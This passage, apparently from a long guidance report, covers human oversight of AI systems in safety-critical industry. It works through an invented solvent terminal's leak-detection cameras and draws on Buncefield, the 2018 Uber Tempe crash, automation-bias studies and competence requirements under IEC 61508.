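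A company cannot assume that the AI system will alert operators to an anomaly. In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the risk-management company DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) warn that an AI algorithm may raise no alarm when it meets a situation it was not trained for. People then have to work out from other information that something is wrong, and even experts may miss small deviations. Markussen and colleagues say that detecting a problem this way takes time and deep insight into the process, which in most cases matters more than insight into how the AI works.

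If an anomaly fails any of the three tests, the company can instead install an engineered safeguard that acts without the operator, have someone check the system independently, or narrow the system's use so that the anomaly can no longer cause harm. Adding a line to the operator's instructions does not help if the operator has no way to see the anomaly.

An anomaly that passes may still require extra work. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the term "highly managed alarm" for an alarm that a company relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident. These alarms need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than others. The company has to manage the whole safety function, which includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out.

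### The main kinds of anomaly

#### Conditions leave the operating domain

The cue should come from something other than the model, such as the terminal's light sensor or its numbered board. On seeing the cue, the operator stops relying on the system and starts the agreed fallback.

#### A sensor degrades or something blocks it

A dirty lens may blur the picture, and a camera that has moved no longer matches the outline on the screen. In either case, the operator should draw no conclusion from an absence of alarms from that camera and should call the technician. Operators can easily get this wrong because a blocked camera may also produce fewer false alarms and so appear to be working better.

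#### The output freezes

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. According to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates Britain's major-hazard sites, the tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled, and the three alarms that used the gauge did not sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in place. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37. The vapour exploded shortly after 6:00 and injured more than 40 people.

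The gauge contained no AI, but a video feed can freeze in much the same way. The supervisors at Buncefield had about two and a half hours to act, so the anomaly passed the time test, but it failed the other two. The cue was a level reading that stayed flat during a delivery. However, the tank's display was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen, and the supervisors usually relied on alarms. The emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected. To shut the pipeline, a supervisor had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site.

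The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They logged only some of these faults, the operations manager did not know how often they happened, and nobody established the cause. In Adelard's terms, people repeatedly detected the error but never explained or corrected it.

When an output freezes, the operator should treat the true value as unknown, get a reading another way, and stop the process if they cannot. An automatic check makes a frozen output much harder to miss. For example, later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when the tank level did not match the filling data.

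#### The AI disagrees with an independent instrument

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses. If a maintenance model rates a generator as healthy but its casing is unusually hot, the operator should act on the reading that indicates more danger until someone has resolved the difference.

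The instrument must be independent because, as Markussen and colleagues point out, poor data can mislead both the software and the operator. At Buncefield, three alarms gave no more protection than one against a stuck gauge, because all three used that gauge's reading.

Comparing measurements can also miss a small leak. Suppose the terminal compares the flow leaving the ship with the flow reaching the tank, and the two can differ by 1% when nothing is wrong. At 500 cubic metres an hour, a leak of 5 cubic metres an hour, or about 83 litres a minute, could go unnoticed.

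#### Performance drifts slowly

According to CISA, a model may become less accurate as it receives data unlike its training data, for example after a change in the production process. Operators usually can't see this decline in a single shift, so the job of recognising it belongs to someone who reviews records for trends over months.

The terminal can learn more from its monthly staged leaks by recording the score as well as whether the alarm sounded. If the alarm threshold is 0.60 and the scores fall from 0.92 to 0.84 and then to 0.71, the system has passed every test but is getting close to missing a leak. The technician has to stage each leak in the same way, because a different hose or different light may also change the score.

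#### The mode changes unexpectedly

After an update, a technician might leave the terminal's system in a test mode that records alarms without sounding them. The operator should be able to recognise this from a permanent label on the screen showing the mode and a message when the mode changes. The operator should then stop relying on the system until the technician confirms that it is in the correct mode.

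Changes in the plant can be just as misleading. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling the tank rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors knowing. At the higher rate, the remaining space in a tank fills in about 61% of the time it would take at the lower rate.

#### An action makes no sense in context

Suppose the terminal buys a second AI system to plan deliveries, and the system recommends pumping solvent into a tank that is already full. The operator can catch the error by checking the tank level, and should reject the recommendation and report it. If a system acts by itself, the operator should first put the plant in a safe state. CISA urges caution with such systems because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

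Adelard notes that an AI system may reach a good result by an unconventional route, and that its first steps may look exactly like a failure. Operators are therefore likely to intervene sometimes when nothing is wrong, so they need a response that does little harm in those cases, such as pausing a delivery.

#### The output is wrong but plausible

Adelard gives the example of a model that should find abnormalities in medical scans but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive cases. The output contains no cue to the mistake, so this anomaly needs independent checking. A doctor might find it by examining the patient or ordering another test.

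### Language-model advisers

Some companies may want a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to answer operators' questions. This adds two anomalies: invented facts and false certainty.

Suppose the terminal's operator asks such an adviser for the maximum pumping rate, and the adviser gives a figure and cites a procedure. The cue appears only if the operator looks up the procedure and finds that it does not exist or contains a different figure. The response is to use the approved document and report the adviser's answer. The company could make this check easier by having the adviser open the relevant page next to every answer. It could also forbid staff to act on any safety figure they have not seen on that page.

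It is harder to make operators responsible for recognising false certainty, because a confident tone is not a useful cue. Adelard explains that language models produce fluent, plausible text whether or not it is correct, and that developers cannot generally eliminate invented content. Asking the model the same question twice helps only a little. Developers usually build in some randomness, so two different answers are a warning, but a model can also repeat the same mistake.

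CISA concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Models have improved since it gave that advice in December 2025, but their remaining errors are not necessarily easier to notice, and an operator who rarely encounters an error may stop checking.

People can still contribute a different kind of check. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person also checked whether results made physical and scientific sense. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors from one group of agents. These figures don't measure how observant the person was, because other agents may have caught many errors first.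 On this evidence, though, a company probably should not rely on one person to find most of an adviser's mistakes.

### What the interface must supply

Adelard wants operators to know the system's current state, any recent changes to it and the conditions in which it has been working. The terminal's screen could show the model version, the mode, the time of the latest picture from each camera, and a line such as "threshold changed on Tuesday". The system and its operators should also use the same terms. If the screen labels a camera "inactive", the operator should not have to guess whether it is broken or has detected nothing.

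An operator who suspects an anomaly needs a way to investigate it. Adelard recommends logs, a record of recent outputs, and a way to trace a result to the data behind it. At the terminal, this might mean replaying the last ten minutes from a camera with the scores displayed. CISA adds that logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, so investigators can later tell whether the operator or the software changed a setting.

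Users should also be able to correct an output, edit parameters or return to a trusted state. The last of these requires a record of the trusted state, which is one reason to store old model versions and settings. But a company should not give every user all these powers. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings. The COMAH Competent Authority criticised this, although it found no sign that the open access had contributed to the accident. The terminal's operator could query the system and stop relying on it, while only the technician could change the threshold or restore an earlier model.

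The company also has to test these controls, because a rollback button that nobody has ever pressed could turn out not to work, like the Buncefield stop button.

### Do explanations help operators catch errors?

Having an AI system explain its outputs is a popular proposal for making its errors visible. The terminal's system might outline the part of the picture that raised the leak score. CISA suggests that operators request explanations, but regards it as an open question whether present techniques are adequate for industrial plants. Adelard is more sceptical and says that current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced an output, although simpler models such as decision trees are easier to follow.

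Recent experiments give little support to the idea that a better display is enough to help operators recognise errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps and added summaries, participants missed small but important errors. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved has some value, but the extra confidence could be dangerous in a control room, because a confident operator has less reason to ask for a second check.

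*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. They tested the code and looked at its results, but did not make the check that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied substantially. An operator may likewise study a camera image carefully when only a gas reading could reveal the leak.

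Medical research is more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reviews evidence that richer explanations, even wrong ones, can increase overreliance, and that time pressure can make errors harder to detect. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compared four commonly studied factors and found that the clinician's prior attitude to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explainability and expertise.

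Clinicians and programmers usually have longer to think than an operator with a leak alarm, so none of these results transfers directly. A more basic limit is that explanations at the terminal only accompany alarms, so they cannot help when the system misses a leak.

Other measures may be more effective. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that people can rely less on bad advice if they have to form their own judgement first. The terminal could show the camera picture for five seconds before the score, which would use little of the 2 minutes 45 seconds to spare. A warning may also help, as *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias.

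A company can test its own display before relying on it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), researchers simulated an AI adviser for 35 clinicians and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations in 10 cases without telling the doctors. The terminal could show its operators recorded scenes, some with wrong scores and others with the wrong part of the picture outlined. If operators accept the false explanations as readily as the real ones, the explanations are not helping them find errors.

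### The terminal's list

The company's first draft lists six anomalies the operator must recognise. The manager and the technician then apply the sorting rule to each.

| Anomaly | Visible cue | Time to act | Response within the operator's authority | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog arrives during unloading | The numbered board becomes hard to read | Several minutes, if the operator acts while the fog is thickening | Ask the ship to slow its pumps and stop; call the second worker | Operator |
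| A camera moves | A tank no longer fits its outline | Enough, if the operator checks before each unloading | Stop relying on the camera; call the technician | Operator |
| A picture freezes | An alarm after ten seconds without a new frame | Enough to start the fallback | Stop relying on the camera; send the second worker, or stop unloading | Operator, once the company has installed the alarm |
| Less solvent reaches the tank than leaves the ship, but no leak alarm sounds | A flow mismatch alarm | About six minutes before solvent reaches the river | Close the valve | Operator |
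| The model slowly gets worse at finding leaks | None during a shift | Weeks or months | None that would correct it | Operations manager, from the monthly staged leaks |
| The model misses a small leak in clear daylight | None that the operator could be expected to notice | Perhaps six minutes | Close the valve, but nothing prompts the operator to do so | Fixed gas detectors with their own alarm |

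The last two rows fail because the operator has no usable cue. The small leak is visible on the screen, but nobody can watch every camera for a whole shift, which is why the company bought the system. The 600 daytime trials support a low miss rate but do not rule out a miss.

The gas detectors raise an alarm for a failure that would otherwise have no symptom, and the operator can then close the valve. Wind can carry vapour away from the detectors, so the technician needs to test them in different winds. If the company decides that the detectors cost too much, it should stop counting on the cameras to find small leaks and keep a second worker on the pipeline by day as well.

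## Checking that a person can do the supervising task

The operator at the invented terminal now has a short list of anomalies to recognise, each with a visible cue, but people often miss things in plain view. Before the company decides what its operators must know, it should check that a trained person could do the job at night, in the time available, after years without a leak.

No standard covers how to check that a person can supervise an AI system. Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, call the lack of human-factors standards for modern AI systems a significant gap. They point to a general American standard, ANSI/HFES 400, for assessing human readiness and performance across a system's life.

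### What automation leaves for people

Automation tends to leave people with the hardest and rarest parts of a job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced this to designers who see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal running, yet they have had little practice.

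Bainbridge thought monitoring could be the worse task, although it looks easier. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The operator then cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

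The argument applies only partly to the terminal. Nobody can watch every camera for a whole shift, but when an alarm puts one picture on the screen, a person may judge that picture quite well. The company should test these two tasks separately.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of process plants and aircraft rather than running a new experiment. Later evidence supports some parts of Bainbridge's argument better than others. What the company expects the person to add also matters. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to perform better than either would alone.

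### How long attention lasts

Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In the best known experiment, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

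"Impossible" is therefore too strong, because people noticed most of the jumps. But a safeguard that misses a quarter of events falls well short of SIL 1, which allows one failure in ten demands. The jumps were also far more frequent than leaks at the terminal. According to the research summary in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), people are worse at detecting failures in automation that seldom fails. Operators may therefore become worse at noticing a leak detector's failures as the detector becomes more reliable.

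Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare events. Somebody must then notice when the alarm fails, which may require "alarms on alarms", such as the terminal's alarm for a frozen picture. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem. People can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so a neat delivery log at the terminal is poor evidence that the operator was paying attention.

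### The time budget

An operator who notices a problem still has to deal with it in time. The company's earlier time check used typical figures, but the operator also has to succeed on a bad night. A stricter check uses slow times and adds a margin:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + margin ≤ time before harm

The time to notice is measured from the start of the leak, so it includes the time the system takes to raise an alarm. For the slow times, the company could use the times that operators beat in 19 out of 20 unannounced drills. The following figures are invented and again assume that solvent reaches the river after six minutes.

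| Step | Typical | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice: the system raises an alarm | 0:30 | 0:30 |
| Notice: the operator finishes a radio call and turns to the screen | 1:00 | 2:00 |
| Understand: the operator studies the picture | 0:40 | 1:30 |
| Decide: the operator chooses to stop the flow | 0:20 | 0:45 |
| Act: the operator presses the button and the valve closes | 0:45 | 0:45 |
| Total | 3:15 | 5:30 |

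The typical times passed the earlier check, but the slow times leave only 30 seconds to spare. If the company wants a margin of one minute, the task fails. Adding up the slow times is pessimistic because the steps will not always all be slow together, but a busy night can easily slow several at once.

The company could tell operators to close the valve if the situation is still unclear after 30 seconds. That would cut the total time in the slow case to 3 minutes 45 seconds, but it would also cause some unnecessary closures.

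Bainbridge gives a rough guide to when a person can be the safeguard. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the company should not build the process.

Understanding also takes longer for someone who has not been following events. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who starts a shift at the terminal in the middle of an unloading could do the same.

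In road vehicles, drivers usually have seconds to take over. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies of automated driving, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took over in about 2.7 seconds on average. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and faster if the situation was urgent or the car gave a warning they could hear or feel. A driver who reacts quickly may still respond badly, so a company should also measure whether the driver avoids the hazard.

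### The death in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a safety plan depends on a person's attention. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests was approaching at about 45 mph. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to supervise.

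The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that filmed the driver.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
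| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", and predicts that it will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
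| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes over | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions. It kept treating her as a new, stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

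Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make the impact less severe. Uber relied mainly on the driver in an emergency, but the alert gave the driver a fifth of a second to respond.

The driver therefore had to notice the danger without help. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The street was lit and nothing blocked the view. The task was possible for somebody watching the road, but Vasquez looked up only about a second before the impact.

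Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving during the 39-minute trip, including 23 times in the last three minutes. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. But her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in* (2023).

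The NTSB saw Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it seldom fails. Lack of training does not explain the crash, because she had completed at least three weeks of training and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. Mackworth's half-hour limit does not explain it either, because she was already looking down at the console before the car reached the public road.

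Uber had done little to prevent this. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet for the notes, so it could run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and gave the driver more to do.

Uber also had cameras that filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, which should have warned Uber that the problem went beyond one careless person. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. Uber's test division had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

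Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, the standard car also avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly.

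The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), the prosecutor who reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber, decided that the company was not criminally liable and gave no detailed reasons for the decision. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

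The prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to supervise the automated car. But the NTSB had concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at this job. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. An attentive driver would not have needed to, so the defence that the task was impossible is weak in this case. But relying on constant attention was a bad plan for a company with 254 test drivers in Tempe alone, because some of them were bound to look away.

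### Accepting a wrong answer

An operator who is paying attention may still accept a wrong output. Most of the evidence on this automation bias comes from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even the very experienced were wrong more often than right. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that made this many errors, so these figures are not estimates of the rate to expect in a clinic.

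AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Predictions from a systematically biased AI model lowered their accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. When explanations were added to the predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

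Bauer cites a more hopeful study as proof that human oversight fails. In this randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read every scan once with AI and once without, 14 days apart. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI.

That percentage is correct but easy to misread, because it is a share of the wrong diagnoses only. The 40 clinicians made 8,000 diagnoses with AI, of which 290 were wrong. In 132 of those 290, or 45.5%, a clinician who had been right without AI followed it to a wrong answer. These cases were 1.7% of all diagnoses. In another 833 cases, a clinician who had been wrong without AI was right with it. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it.

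The bias was still strong when the AI was wrong. The study's figures imply that in these cases, clinicians who had been right on their own switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers had shown them examples of wrong AI diagnoses beforehand and warned them not to rely on the system completely. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. A company therefore cannot find out whether its operators have this bias by asking them.

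*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites similar results for heart recordings. Clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Whether people and AI do better together

In the knee study, the AI alone was right in about 91% of the readings. Clinicians with AI were right more often than the AI alone or the average clinician alone. Even the sports-medicine experts improved, from 96.5% without AI to 98.2% with it.

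This success does not transfer directly to a leak detector. The main concern at the terminal is a missed leak, but the AI mostly helped clinicians avoid seeing tears that were not there. The share of real tears they found rose only from 90.9% to 93.8%, which could have been chance. The clinicians also had no other task while they read the scans.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it where the AI alone was better. The knee study is a partial exception, because the AI was better than the average clinician and combining them still improved performance. The screen showed how reliable the AI was at each level of confidence, which may have helped.

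Checking can also do more harm than good. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

As AI improves, people will outperform it on fewer tasks. In *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists for anterior cruciate ligament*, a meta-analysis of AI on the same knee injury, de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues (2026) already find AI about as accurate as radiologists. A company should therefore compare people with the AI on its own task again whenever the system changes, because human checks that used to improve the results may now make them worse.

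### One real alarm in 7,700

At the terminal, the operator's hardest problem may be that almost every alarm is false. Suppose that the site has 0.1 real leaks a year, or one every ten years, and that the system misses 5% of them. It then raises 0.095 real alarms a year. If it also raises two false alarms a day, that makes 730 a year:

(730 + 0.095) / 0.095 ≈ 7,700

About one alarm in 7,700 is real. An operator who works a quarter of the hours would answer about 180 false alarms a year and a real one about once in 42 years. An operator who dismissed every alarm without checking it would almost always be right, and would soon come to see checking as a waste of time.

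The system may still be good, because two false alarms a day from a whole set of cameras is not many. If false alarms fell to one a month, about one alarm in 130 would be real.

Raising the alarm threshold is the easy way to reduce false alarms, but it also causes more misses. Suppose the system detects 95% of leaks and raises two false alarms a day, and operators act on only 70% of real alarms. Together they stop 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%, of leaks. With a higher threshold, the system might detect only 85% of leaks but raise one false alarm a week. If operators then acted on 90% of real alarms, the less sensitive system would give better protection, with about 77% of leaks stopped. These response rates are invented, and a real company would have to measure them in drills before changing the threshold.

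### When a human check makes a strong system worse

Some people would take the operator out of the decision altogether. If the system detects 95% of leaks and the operator wrongly dismisses one real alarm in ten, together they stop only 85.5% of leaks. The human check raises the share of missed leaks from 5% to 14.5%. A similar error occurred in Austin, where a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and a remote agent then wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

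This objection is often right about vetoes, but people can do more than veto. An operator who can close the valve without an alarm may stop a leak that the system missed, perhaps after getting a call from the ship or smelling solvent. This makes missed leaks less likely but causes some unnecessary closures. Letting the operator dismiss alarms prevents some unnecessary closures but makes missed leaks more likely. A company can therefore keep the operator's power to act and limit the power to dismiss, for example by requiring a second person to agree before anyone cancels a high-scoring alarm.

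A system's good test results also apply only within its operating domain, and the person may be the one who notices that conditions have changed. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists wrongly treat the variability of human performance as a liability to remove or control, when few of their usual solutions would work without it. That is a good reason to keep the terminal staffed by people who can improvise, but it does not show that they should approve every alarm.

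The company can settle much of this by experiment. It could use recorded scenes, with and without staged leaks, to compare the system alone, operators alone, and operators with the system. If the system does best alone, the operator's approval should not be a condition for stopping the flow. The scenes should include fog, dirty lenses and other difficult conditions, or the test will favour the system.

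### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The case is strongest for having the system move to a safe state automatically. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and Volvo's simulations suggest that automatic braking could have saved Herzberg without the driver's help. False alarms are the difficulty at the terminal, because nobody would accept 730 automatic closures a year.

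A second type of sensor could make automatic closure practical. Suppose the gas detectors also raise two false alarms a day, at times unrelated to the cameras' false alarms. False alarms from both systems would occur within a minute of each other only about twice a year. If each system also independently detects 95% of leaks, both would detect the same leak about 90% of the time, and roughly one double alarm in 23 would be real. The terminal could stop the ship's pumps and close the valve automatically on a double alarm, and leave single alarms to the operator. Engineers would first have to confirm the pipeline could withstand the closure. They should also check several months of records, because a harmless release of vapour might set off both types of sensor and make double alarms much more common.

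Fewer false alarms would also help the operator, but some ways of reducing them add risk. Uber's one-second delay made needless braking less likely, but it used up time the car needed to brake for real hazards. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

Another approach is to hide the AI's output when it is likely to mislead. In the knee study, the researchers estimated that withholding such diagnoses would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this from existing answers and did not test it on clinicians. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, explore a similar method for predictions that may be less accurate for certain groups of patients. Hiding output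 suits a second opinion better than an alarm, because a radiologist without a suggestion still reads the scan, while an operator without an alarm may assume that nothing is leaking. If the terminal used this method, the screen would have to show when the system was not assessing a camera.

The case for giving each operator fewer things to supervise rests mostly on reasoning and on accidents such as the one in Tempe. After that crash, Uber went back to two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said the second person and the cameras begin to address the problem. Uber made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The cameras can detect only where drivers are looking, and a bored driver can stare at the road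 without taking it in. At the terminal, the cheapest way to give the operator less to supervise would be to have somebody else handle the radio and the delivery log while a ship unloads.

Active tasks are popular, but there is little evidence that they work. Cabrall (2019) offers a framework for improving people's attention while they supervise automated driving, which can help a company list its options. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Manual control is more promising than a token task such as filling in a log, because it requires the operator to understand the process. Rules about posture do not seem to be enough. Uber required its drivers to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, but Vasquez still watched her phone.

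Opinions differ on planting test faults. Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often just to keep the operator alert, because the operator will stop trusting it. Airport security uses a milder version, in which the scanner inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags. The terminal could play a recorded leak once a week at a random time, and operators would know that these tests happen. About one alarm in 15 would then show a leak, real or recorded, instead of one in 7,700, so checking each alarm would be worthwhile again.

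The tests would also measure how well the operators perform, which is perhaps the better reason to run them. If operators responded correctly to 59 tests in a row, a little over a year's worth, the company could claim that they miss at most 5% of such alarms. The claim would apply to the operators as a group and to leaks like those in the recordings.

The test must not weaken the real safeguard. If the software blocks the valve button during a test, a fault could leave it blocked during a leak. Running the tests between ships would be safer, because the operator can then press the button and the valve can close. But operators would soon notice that tests never happen during unloading, so the company could also run some tests then that end when the operator reaches for the button. A colleague in the room would stop the operator's hand and start the next recording only after checking that nothing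 is leaking.

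## Setting competence requirements and justifying them

The company at the invented terminal can use recorded leaks to measure how well operators respond to alarms, but it still has to decide how well they must respond before they can work alone. The law gives little help, since the EU's AI Act requires only "necessary competence". The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance on autonomous systems (SCSC, 2022) expressly leaves staff competence to each organisation. The company therefore has to set its own standard and should be able to explain it to an inspector or to an operator who fails the test.

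### From the task to the evidence

The company can derive each requirement by defining, in order, the allocated task, the required performance, the knowledge and skills needed, their required level, and the acceptable evidence.

The allocation table defines the night operator's task as judging a leak alarm and closing the valve if the leak looks real. The time budget determines how quickly the operator must do this. Subtracting the alarm delay, the valve's closing time and the one-minute margin from the six minutes available leaves 3 minutes 45 seconds from the alarm to pressing the button. The company must also decide how reliably the operator must meet this limit, which takes a separate calculation.

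The company lists the knowledge and skills only after this. The operator has to tell solvent vapour from steam on a camera picture, close the valve if the picture is still unclear after 30 seconds, and find the button if the lights fail. Cogent Skills' *CMS Guidelines COMAH sites* (2022), written for major-hazard sites such as the terminal, include an overview of hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a task into smaller and smaller steps. This analysis might show, for example, that the operator must check the time on the picture before judging what it shows.

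A person's level of competence determines how much they may do alone. Generowicz (2013), in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*, describes a five-step scale by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. The first step is the novice, who follows rules inflexibly. Higher on the scale is the competent person, who takes account of the situation. A novice could answer alarms by day with a colleague in the room. The night operator needs to be at least competent because they have nobody to ask.

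The last step is to decide what evidence would show that a person meets the requirement, such as correct responses to unannounced tests.

A company should base competence requirements on the operator's tasks rather than on the courses available to buy. For example, a supplier may offer a day on how neural networks learn. If no task in the operator's row depends on that knowledge, the operator would gain more from a day spent on recorded alarms.

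Specific wording also helps assessors agree on whether an operator meets a criterion. STFC's *SC40*, a safety code for British public research laboratories, asks for "a good working knowledge of the layout and operation of the system". Two assessors could easily disagree about whether an operator has that knowledge, but they are less likely to disagree about whether the operator pressed a button within 3 minutes 45 seconds.

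### What IEC 61508 asks a company to weigh

The first edition of IEC 61508 made competence mandatory only for people who assess functional safety, according to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*. The second edition, from 2010, extended the requirement to everyone with a defined task.

Clause 6 of Part 1 now requires people to have the competence relevant to their specific duties. The 61508 Association's *Safety-Related System Competence Guidelines* stress that this does not require everyone to be a functional safety expert. Someone who installs a pressure transmitter, for example, must be competent to do that. The company must also keep competence up to date and continue to assess it.

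The clause lists factors a company has to consider when deciding how much competence is appropriate. The table applies the main ones to the terminal's night operator.

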